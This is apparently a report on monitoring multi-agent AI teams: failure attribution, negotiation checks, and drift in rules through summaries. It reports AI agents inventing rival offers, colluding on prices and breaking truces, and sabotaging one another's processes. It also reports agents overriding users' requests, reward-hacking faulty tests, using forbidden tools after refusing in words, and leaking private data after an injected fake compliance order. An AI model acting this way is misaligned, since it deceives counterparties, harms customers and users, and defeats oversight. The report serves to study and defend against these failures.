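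Wrong labels can lead models to present weak claims as established. When a weaker model supplied the labels, the answering models did this in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label. The operator should therefore test the labeller on claims whose support is already known, including some that should be accepted. Labels also don't show how reliable a source is, since two independent sources can both be wrong.

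### Finding where an error entered

After a team fails, an overseer needs to know which agent introduced the error and at which step. Researchers call identifying them failure attribution. They score a method by its agent accuracy, the share of failures for which it names the right agent, and its step accuracy, the share for which it finds the exact step. The method should find the earliest decisive error, which is the first one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

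*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, a set of records of failed agent teams with the error marked. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the first paper reported accuracies of 25.5% on one part of the test and 8.8% on the other for identifying the step where the error occurred.

Newer methods do better by examining how each agent used what it received. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example where a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the others carry the mistake into the final answer. Tracing the answer back would lead to the program, although its output was correct.

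BLADE estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then asks a model whether the agent used them faithfully, accepted them without checking, misread them, or passed on an error already in them. It then makes a final judgment based on these findings and the whole record. On 1,228 failed runs from five sets, BLADE averaged 66.8% agent accuracy and 57.6% step accuracy without access to the right answers. Running it on all of them cost about $1.90.

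Step accuracy varied widely around this average. It was 31.0% and 54.0% on two sets of natural failures, and 80.9% on a set in which researchers had inserted errors into successful runs. Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* why results on inserted errors can be misleading. On one group of 311 such runs, a simple classifier found every error, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56–59%. The classifier read the words of each step in isolation and could not compare a claim with the evidence.

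Models trained on those runs scored nearly 100%, but they had learned that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after that point, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. An operator choosing a method should give most weight to its results on natural failures.

**Asking the agents themselves.** In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a failed team reviews its own work and that of the other agents, then votes privately on which part of the system caused the failure. The researchers compared this with a single model that reads the whole record, and also tried letting the agents share their reviews or question one another before voting. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method identified the cause, using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

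| Test | Single judge | Private votes | Votes after sharing reviews | Votes after sharing and questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (121 failures) | 30.6 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Simulated rehabilitation clinic | 17.3 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| Simulated trading firm | 53.9 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 66.7 |

Private votes beat the single judge on all three tests with each of the three models, although one of the nine differences could be due to chance. The single judge is a weak baseline on Who&When, where picking an agent at random would be right about 36% of the time. The voting software also had the number of parts at fault and named that many, while the judge could name any number, including none.

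Sharing reviews did the most damage in the trading firm, because repetition misled the agents. One analyst's data contained a harmless anomaly, which most agents mentioned in their reviews. After reading about it several times, many agents still voted for the real culprit but also voted for the analyst, who then received at least as many votes as the culprit. An overseer should therefore collect the agents' accounts separately.

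Private voting works only after the session has ended, and it used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single judge. POIROT was also poor at detecting an agent that appeared to do its job while undermining it. Even with sharing and questioning, the agents identified this culprit in only 3 of 51 runs.

Sometimes no single step is to blame for a false conclusion. The agents made the false claim about the backup only because the database agent sent a vague message, the server agent guessed, the security agent dropped a qualification and the customer agent miscounted. The database agent's message fits the definition of a decisive error because it was the first mistake, but correcting only that message would leave the other three agents' habits unchanged.

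For now, attribution is most useful for deciding what a person should read first. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a method that checks one step at a time found the exact step in 22–27% of Who&When failures, but came within three steps in about 60%.

### Model judges and questions without a known answer

An operator might have another model judge whether the team's argument is sound, but the same things that mislead the team can mislead the judge. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment with a shared news feed in which acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% under both majority voting and review by a judge, even though the judge could read the original material. The agents gave different explanations, but these could all rest on the same unverified connection between true facts.

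A judge with no knowledge of the subject can rely on little except the argument. The models that Metales and colleagues tested accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Likewise, a judge that reads only the team's summary cannot discover that the backup failed. The judge needs access to the tool outputs and should have to name the log entry that supports each claim it accepts.

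Before relying on a judge, the operator can test it with pairs of equally confident arguments for the same conclusion, one with evidence in the log and one without. A good judge accepts the first and rejects the second. The test needs both kinds because a judge that rejects everything would pass a test made only of bad arguments, but would stop the team from working. Telling the judge to try to disprove claims may also help. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports that this caught suspicious data that a reviewer had approved when asked to confirm it, but the evidence comes from the project's own use, not a controlled comparison.

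Some questions can't be answered before the team has to act. For example, nobody can know at 8 p.m. whether attackers will find a way past the new filter before morning. The overseer can still check the facts behind an estimate and have two agents make separate estimates before comparing them. If the estimates differ widely, the evidence doesn't settle the question, but agreement isn't proof either, because the agents may share a mistaken assumption.

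The team can then ask what would happen if its estimate were wrong. Waiting could expose the server to a new form of the attack for a night, but the clinics could lose three days of appointments if the installation failed. The agents can't determine from the log which risk the company should prefer, so they should present both to the manager before 9 p.m. and clearly mark the estimate as uncertain.

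## Checking what agents claim and concede when they bargain

The earlier checks are meant for agents that should share what they know. When agents bargain for different people, an agent that reveals everything will usually get a worse deal for its user, so an overseer can't treat every omission as a fault. The overseer has to distinguish legitimate silence from false statements and check whether the deal stays within what the user allowed.

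### One sale

Suppose one agent is selling a used printer and another wants to buy it. The seller will accept $60 or more, and the buyer will pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation prices, beyond which each would rather not trade. The $40 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a sale. At $70, the seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $30. At $80, they split the surplus equally. If they don't agree, neither gains anything.

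Each reservation price is private information, known to one party but not the other. A buyer who learns that the seller would take $60 can offer $60 and wait. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) found that a simple rule-based agent averaged 70% of the gain available above its user's limit. When Liu added one sentence stating that limit, the gain fell to zero. This is a worst case, because the simulated opponent always exploited a disclosed limit, which current models often fail to do.

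A commitment is a restriction a party places on its own later choices. If the buyer caps its agent's spending at $70 and the agent can't change the cap, "I can't pay more than $70" is a real commitment, and the seller must choose between $70 and no sale. If the cap is $100, the same words are a bluff. Accepting an offer is also a commitment, because it binds the user.

### Judging "I have another offer at 85"

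Suppose the seller's agent writes, "I have another offer at 85." If this is true, the seller's reservation price has risen from $60 to $85, the surplus has shrunk to $15, and selling for $70 would be a mistake. If it is false, a buyer who believes it may pay $86 for a printer that was available for $70.

The words alone don't show which is the case. A monitor needs to know whether the seller's agent had received an offer when it wrote the message, since an offer that arrives an hour later doesn't make the statement honest. A question about whether the printer is still for sale doesn't count as an offer. The offer also has to be for the same printer, still open and on comparable terms. If the other buyer's $85 includes delivery that costs the seller $20, the offer is worth $65, less than the first buyer's $70.

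The seller's overseer can look all of this up in the selling agent's messages and tool outputs. The buyer's overseer has no access to those records, and so can only ask for evidence or tell the buying agent not to raise its bid because of the claim. A marketplace that hosts both agents could check the claim without showing either side the other's records.

Agents do invent such offers. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 made up quotes from competitors when it negotiated with suppliers.

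### Agents mislead each other but gain little

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents bargain over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a price and a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price, and an uninformed agent knew only the range that price came from. Each of five models played both roles, with 80 trials per condition.

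Economic theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus. In the experiment, the informed side took less than half with every model, whether it was buying or selling. The table gives the informed side's share and its honesty score from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means fully helpful, even against its own interest.

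| Model | Informed seller: share of surplus | Informed seller: honesty | Informed buyer: share of surplus | Informed buyer: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 1.09 | 31.8% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 1.04 | 35.1% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 1.20 | 36.9% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 1.13 | 33.4% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 1.25 | 34.5% | 1.23 |

The uninformed agents seem to have benefited from their ignorance. In about two thirds of trials they opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, which worked like a commitment to a tough position. The informed agents opened more softly and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible. When the researchers removed the messages and let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, the uninformed side still did better, so most of the effect came from the offers rather than the messages.

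GPT-5.2 assigned the honesty scores. A second judge model gave somewhat different scores but ranked the experiments almost identically. Each model bargained only against itself.

Dishonesty may become profitable. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, without rewarding deception. It got better prices and became less honest. One trained seller charged so much that the average price exceeded the buyer's limit. A trained buyer lost nearly all its advantage when the researchers removed the messages, which suggests that it had learned to gain from what it wrote.

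### Bluffing and deception

People who bargain expect some bluffing. A seller who would take $60 can ask for $100 without deceiving anyone, because an asking price is not a claim about the lowest acceptable price. The seller can also refuse to say what the lowest price is. "I can't go below $80" is a harder case because it is false, but experienced negotiators often hear such statements and discount them. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers follow this convention and ordinarily don't treat a party's stated estimate of value, or its stated intentions about an acceptable settlement, as a statement of material fact.

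An invented rival offer is deception by this standard because it describes an event that never happened, and the listener usually can't check it. A false statement about the printer's condition or about what the agent is allowed to promise is also deception.

The honesty scale used by Miceli-Barone and colleagues covers what agents claim about their own reservation prices, so some of the low scores probably reflect bluffs that many human negotiators would tolerate. But bluffing about price is only an accepted convention when both sides know to expect it. Someone selling a single bicycle to a company's purchasing agent may take "this is the most I can pay" literally. The convention also doesn't excuse an agent that misleads its own user or a colleague working for the same employer.

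An operator can adopt a stricter rule that is also easier to monitor. The agent may keep its limit secret and open with an ambitious price, but it may not state anything false, even about its limit. The monitor then only has to compare statements with records, not guess what the listener expected. However, an honest agent may get worse prices from opponents that bluff. None of these experiments included a strictly honest agent, so the size of that loss is unknown.

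### Losses that users don't notice

An agent can make a bad deal for its user even when nobody lies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether customers are likely to want about 80 units or about 40. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

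In the 2,160 baseline negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The researchers compared the results with an equilibrium, a prediction of what perfectly rational parties would do if they drew the right conclusions from each other's offers. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

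These averages include contracts on which one side could expect to lose money. The researchers had instructed the agents to reject such contracts, but the weakest models accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and none for the strongest. Nearly all of these losses came from the two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Software can catch this error before anyone signs, using a one-line calculation. For example, it could flag a seller who is about to accept $2,000 for 80 units that cost $2,400 to make.

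How agents divide the surplus is a separate question from whether they avoid losses. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% when it sold to the other companies' best models. The split depended most on how patient each side was instructed to be. By choosing a model and writing its instructions, an operator therefore influences how much the user will gain.

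Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how hard it is for users to notice a worse result. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave each person's agent $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on the office's messaging system without anyone approving the deals. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

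The company also ran three parallel markets whose trades nobody carried out. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

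Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and both models are now old. Still, the experiment suggests that operators should not treat satisfaction as evidence that an agent bargained well. An operator can learn more by replaying past negotiations with a stronger model in the user's place and comparing the prices.

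### When one party wants the talks to fail

If the same parties meet repeatedly, a monitor can also check their past behaviour. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. The agents represented organisations such as a company and a funding ministry. Each deal settled five issues and needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each project the agents scored one another's trustworthiness, and only these scores carried over to the next.

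The honest agents soon identified the saboteur. By the fifth project in the main setting, they gave it the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. When the researchers also explained to the agents how to use the scores in proposals and votes, Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate rose from 45.5% to 68.5% in its best setting. Random scores with the same explanation produced no significant gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less, although its scores were at least as accurate.

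Every project had a deal that all four honest agents could accept and pass without the saboteur. Some voted no to hold out for better terms, and others assumed that the saboteur's rejection already meant the deal would fail. An overseer who spots a party acting in bad faith should therefore also tell the agents how to respond, for example by looking for a deal that the rest can pass.

### Agreements at outsiders' expense

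Sellers who cooperate honestly and stay within their mandates can still harm their customers. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they all sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. Customers choose the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards the wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

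In the second case, which economists call tacit collusion, the messages contain no agreement for a monitor to find. Tacit collusion can persist because each seller expects that if it cuts its price, the others will follow and everyone will earn less. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that prices rose when researchers inserted worries about a price war into agents' reasoning. Small differences in the instructions also changed how far prices exceeded the competitive level.

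Reading the agents' reasoning traces is of limited help. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and found that colluding models could reason faithfully. The model whose traces best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's traces misrepresented the structure of its decisions but accurately showed its intention to cooperate, so a monitor might have caught it.

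A monitor should also compare prices with what sellers would charge if they were competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22% above that level with two agents that valued future profits, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing language models with a simpler learning algorithm prevented stable collusion. An operator could expect less tacit collusion in markets with many sellers of different kinds, though the percentages depend on the simulation.

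Agents can also understand the law and ignore it. TechRepublic reports that in the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Customers benefit when a price-fixing deal collapses, but an agent that breaks such a deal may also break a legitimate one.

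Telling agents not to collude is often not enough. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep colluding despite such warnings when it was profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. An operator with several selling agents can remove their private channels and use software to flag prices that stay well above cost.

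### Agreements at the users' own expense

Agents sometimes settle a conflict by giving up what their users asked for. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the server's software in a different programming language. The orders were incompatible, and none of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched how the agents responded for four hours, in 120 runs per model.

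With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

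A truce is better than sabotage, but its terms matter to the users. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest over which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted in its trace that it should avoid appearing to choose them for its own benefit. The two losing agents then conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

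A monitor that checked only for hostility would have approved this outcome, but none of the three users had allowed the agents to decide by contest whose order to follow. When agents can't carry out all their orders, they may propose a solution, but the people who gave the orders have to choose.

Most conflicts between users are less stark. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies requests that compete for a shared resource but leave room for compromise. Its 77 scenarios cover a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The paper compares a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each agent serves one user.

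The teams usually did worse than the coordinator, even when the agents could talk to each other. When users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Claude Sonnet 5 teams reached 12%, compared with 32% for the coordinator. In larger teams, many agents never acted.

The group orders show how a user's request can get lost. One person in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of completed runs, the agent placing the order either had this request from its own user or was sent it by another agent. But the request was in that agent's context in only 47–67% of completed runs when it placed the order. In the rest, the agent ordered before reading its messages, and the final order honoured the request much less often.

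Stopping the agent from placing the order until it had read every message helped. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with this block and 45.5% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

The agents also overrode and misrepresented people, even though they were arranging a shared order, where nobody would expect bluffing. In 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, an agent made at least one change that went against the special request, such as removing an item someone had asked for. Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about a person in 58% of runs, although the judge was another copy of Opus 5.

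The group's total result can hide such treatment. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an overseer needs to see each user's result as well as the total.

A coordinator would avoid some of these problems, but a buyer and a seller can't safely share one, because it would have access to both reservation prices. A coordinator suits people who share a resource and have little to hide from one another.

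### Four checks before a deal is binding

An overseer can run four checks, in the order given in the table, before an agent's deal binds its user. The studies support the separate checks, but nobody has tested the sequence as a whole. Suppose the agent selling the printer has drafted these four messages:

| Draft message | What the monitor compares it with | What the monitor finds |
|---|---|---|
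| "I have another offer at 85." | The agent's private records | Someone asked whether the printer was available, but nobody offered a price. |
| "I'll accept 70." | The current mandate | At noon the user raised the minimum from $60 to $75. |
| "That includes a year of free repairs." | The agent's authority | The user authorised a sale, and nothing else. |
| "The other sellers and I will all stay at 70." | The effect on people outside the deal | Later buyers would have less choice and might pay more. |

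**Statements against private records.** The monitor checks for evidence behind each factual claim before the message is sent, because the other side may act on a false claim immediately. It should also stop messages that reveal the user's limit. In tests of 17 open-weight models, Liu found that agents revealed the limit in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model, and accepted a deal worse than the limit in 1–26%. One agent told a broadband company that its client would complain to regulators unless they agreed on at least $145, and the company paid exactly that amount.

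**Concessions against the mandate.** Software can check each offer against the user's limit, but it has to use the current limit. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer that mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of talks. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. In Liu's tests, a simulated user tightened the limit partway through some negotiations, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. Limits can also weaken when the user hasn't changed them, as the next section explains.

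**Unauthorized commitments.** The monitor looks for anything the user would have to deliver, pay or disclose, and checks who approved it. In Liu's tests, agents closed deals or shared protected documents without the required approval in 2–23% of negotiations. A message from the other side doesn't count as approval. One agent handed over its client's passport number and home address after the other side's message included an order disguised as an automated compliance check.

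In Liu's test, which used only one model, a program that checked binding actions removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. It didn't stop agents from revealing secrets, because it didn't read their messages, so it can't replace the first check. In the study, 48% of agreements broke at least one duty to the user, so a signed deal shouldn't count as a success by itself. For large purchases, Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period when the user can still cancel.

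**Effects on third parties.** The monitor lists everyone who would pay more, wait longer or lose something under a deal they didn't agree to, and compares their position with and without the deal. The clinic in *Worse Together* had a full calendar, so booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues counted the booking as a success only if the displaced patient also got a new appointment. A monitor can find such people, but a person should decide whether the harm to them is acceptable.

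The first three checks protect the user and the other side, and software can do much of the work. The last needs more judgement, and it still matters when a deal has passed the others. Two sellers that fix a price can tell each other the truth, keep to their limits and promise only what their users allow, and their customers will still pay too much.

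## Detecting drift in goals, limits and responsibility

A monitor that reads one message at a time can miss drift, because each step is only a small change from the last. In the software-update example, the rule about downtime might weaken like this:

| Time | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. | The company's instructions | A person must approve any downtime. |
| 5 p.m. | Summary of the discussion so far | Get approval for outages. |
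| 6 p.m. | Handover to the server agent | Long outages need approval. |
| 7.30 p.m. | Message from the server agent | Twenty minutes is short, so this is routine maintenance. |
| 8 p.m. | Final plan | Routine maintenance at 11 p.m. No approvals outstanding. |

A monitor that compared each line only with the previous one might accept them all. Even "no approvals outstanding" is true in a sense, since nobody has asked for one. To detect that the plan breaks the rule, the monitor needs the rule's original wording and the fact that installation stops the server.

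Single agents drift in the same way. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that goal drift is hard to catch in real time because each action looks plausible in its immediate context. A check at the end may catch the drift, but only after the agent has done a lot of work in the wrong direction.

### Five ways to lose a rule

Li and colleagues, who coined the term constraint drift, distinguish five modes according to where in the work a rule stops controlling what the agents do. The modes can overlap, and one evening could produce all of them:

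- In memory drift, a summary or stored note blurs the rule or leaves it out. "Any downtime" becomes "outages" and then "long outages".
- In authority drift, a permission grows as agents pass it on. The company asked the team to decide whether to install the update, but the handover tells the server agent to "take care of tonight's installation", which it reads as permission to go ahead.
- In information-flow drift, private data reaches someone who shouldn't have it. The database agent asks the supplier whether the update can run without downtime, and attaches a log that contains patients' names.
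- In accountability drift, the log shows an action but not what justified it. The word "approved" appears beside the installation, with no sign of who approved it or whether they knew about the twenty minutes.
- In utility-induced drift, agents score better by weakening a rule. If the company rates them on how fast they install security updates, waiting for the manager costs them points, and training on those ratings may teach them to find reasons not to ask.

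Li and colleagues support most of this with argument alone. They measured only information flow and accountability, by replaying the AgentLeak runs described earlier. A filter on final answers cut the share of runs with a leak in those answers to 2.9%, but the share with a leak anywhere stayed at about 69%. When software also checked messages and shared memory, the share with a leak anywhere fell to 5.7%, and the software logged the reason for each decision.

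Agents in a replay can't react, so this doesn't show whether they could have finished their tasks with the redacted text or would have found another way to pass on the data. The paper doesn't measure memory, authority or utility-induced drift.

### What summaries do to local rules

Chen (2026) tested memory drift directly in *Governance Decay* by giving agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule with the full history in context. After software replaced the history with a short summary, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for the two worst models and zero for the best.

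The agents broke the rule because the summary had dropped it. Model judges examined 81 of the runs with summaries. No agent broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary kept it, but 40% of the agents in the other 63 did. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules specific to one organisation in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% of runs with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An operator should therefore test the summariser as well as the agents.

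Violations of these local rules, such as a spending limit, rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general norms such as protecting passwords, which models often follow without being told. The rule about downtime is local because a model couldn't learn from its training that this company wants a person to approve a twenty-minute stop. Violations also increased with repeated summarizing, from zero to 78% over four successive summaries.

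Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps the exact rule outside the summary and reinserts it afterwards. This brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of the permitted requests. The summaries in the main experiment were deliberately very short, which may have raised the violation rates. But with LangMem, a ready-made tool for agent memory, the two models tested broke the rule in 70% and 95% of runs.

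An agent with the right goal in context may still drift from it if the history shows another agent abandoning that goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) placed agents in a simulated stock market with instructions to maximise profits. Recent models kept to that goal under pressure, but often drifted when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had done so.

### How cheating spreads between agents

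Agents can also start ignoring a rule that is still in their instructions because they see another agent break it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems that each had one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

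When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether software had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in a debate often give in to a majority, but here a single accepted cheat in the record was enough to make cheating more common. The cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

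A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. An operator can therefore prompt cheating just by describing how an automatic check works.

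**Rejecting a cheat.** Rejecting a cheat made agents less likely to copy it but didn't stop them. The share of agents who copied a cheat fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejection removes the apparent permission to cheat, but agents can still see a working method in the record. Deleting the rejected code from the record might help, but Vaid didn't test this.

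**Carryover to a new task.** Agents then received a second problem with an empty record. Among those continuing in the same conversation, 70% cheated if their first record had shown an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. After a violation, it may therefore be safer to start a new agent from the mandate and a list of facts than to continue the old conversation.

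**Larger networks.** Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and the record had no labels. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

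**Warnings.** An honest agent could slow the spread of cheating by posting a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if the software had already accepted it. In a test without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. A note above the honest agent's code in the record made almost no difference. Warnings should therefore go out as messages, before the software accepts the work. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

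Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's record in one setting may not carry over to another. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

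In a reasoning trace, this kind of drift can look like respect for precedent. One of Vaid's agents wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". In the update example, the server agent might find that a colleague restarted the server last month without approval and that the restart was logged as "completed successfully". A monitor should flag any plan that cites an earlier action, rather than a rule or a person, as its permission.

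### When every agent leaves safety to another

Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why their teams built less safe programs than single agents did. Their main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the safety of the whole to others. To measure this on the sepsis task, they had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, saw that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to take each of these steps.

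An agent that saw the harm but didn't try to fix it could name another agent that should fix it, argue that it didn't need fixing, or carry on without comment. A monitor that reads only messages will miss the last case. To catch it, a monitor has to compare the test results an agent received with what the agent did next.

Across five Claude models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. When the researchers compared runs with the same testing, discovery and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. On the news recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that share could be due to chance.

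The researchers also tried several remedies. The table shows how much each one improved safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

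The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It had to make sure the finished system met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so. The safety document listed requirements for the whole system. The manager agent wrote it before dividing up the work and gave it to every coder. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. The document didn't make teams test more, so it probably worked by making the coders more cautious.

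Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety didn't close the gap either. Giving one agent the authority to fix problems worked better.

The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the teams' ethics scores above a single agent's. All these results come from Claude models, and the safer programs cost more to run or attracted fewer readers.

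### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's statement that it will respect a limit is weak evidence that it will. Yu, Carroll and Bentley asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun" (*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, 2026). Six refused in words, but four of those then used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and then wrote code to remove the record. The software treated the refusal as ordinary text, so the agent's loop kept running.

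This was a pilot with one run per model, the models are old, and the scoring counted any tool use as a failure, even reading a file. Larger studies have found similar gaps. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave harmful requests to six models that were current in early 2026. Even when told to check that each tool call was authorised, the models refused the request but also made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

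The refusals that Cartagena and Teixeira counted came in the final message, after the tool calls. Some of these agents may therefore have recognised the problem only after acting, which is as harmful as not recognising it if the action is irreversible. Blocking forbidden calls made no detectable difference to how often the agents attempted them, but it reduced leaks of private data.

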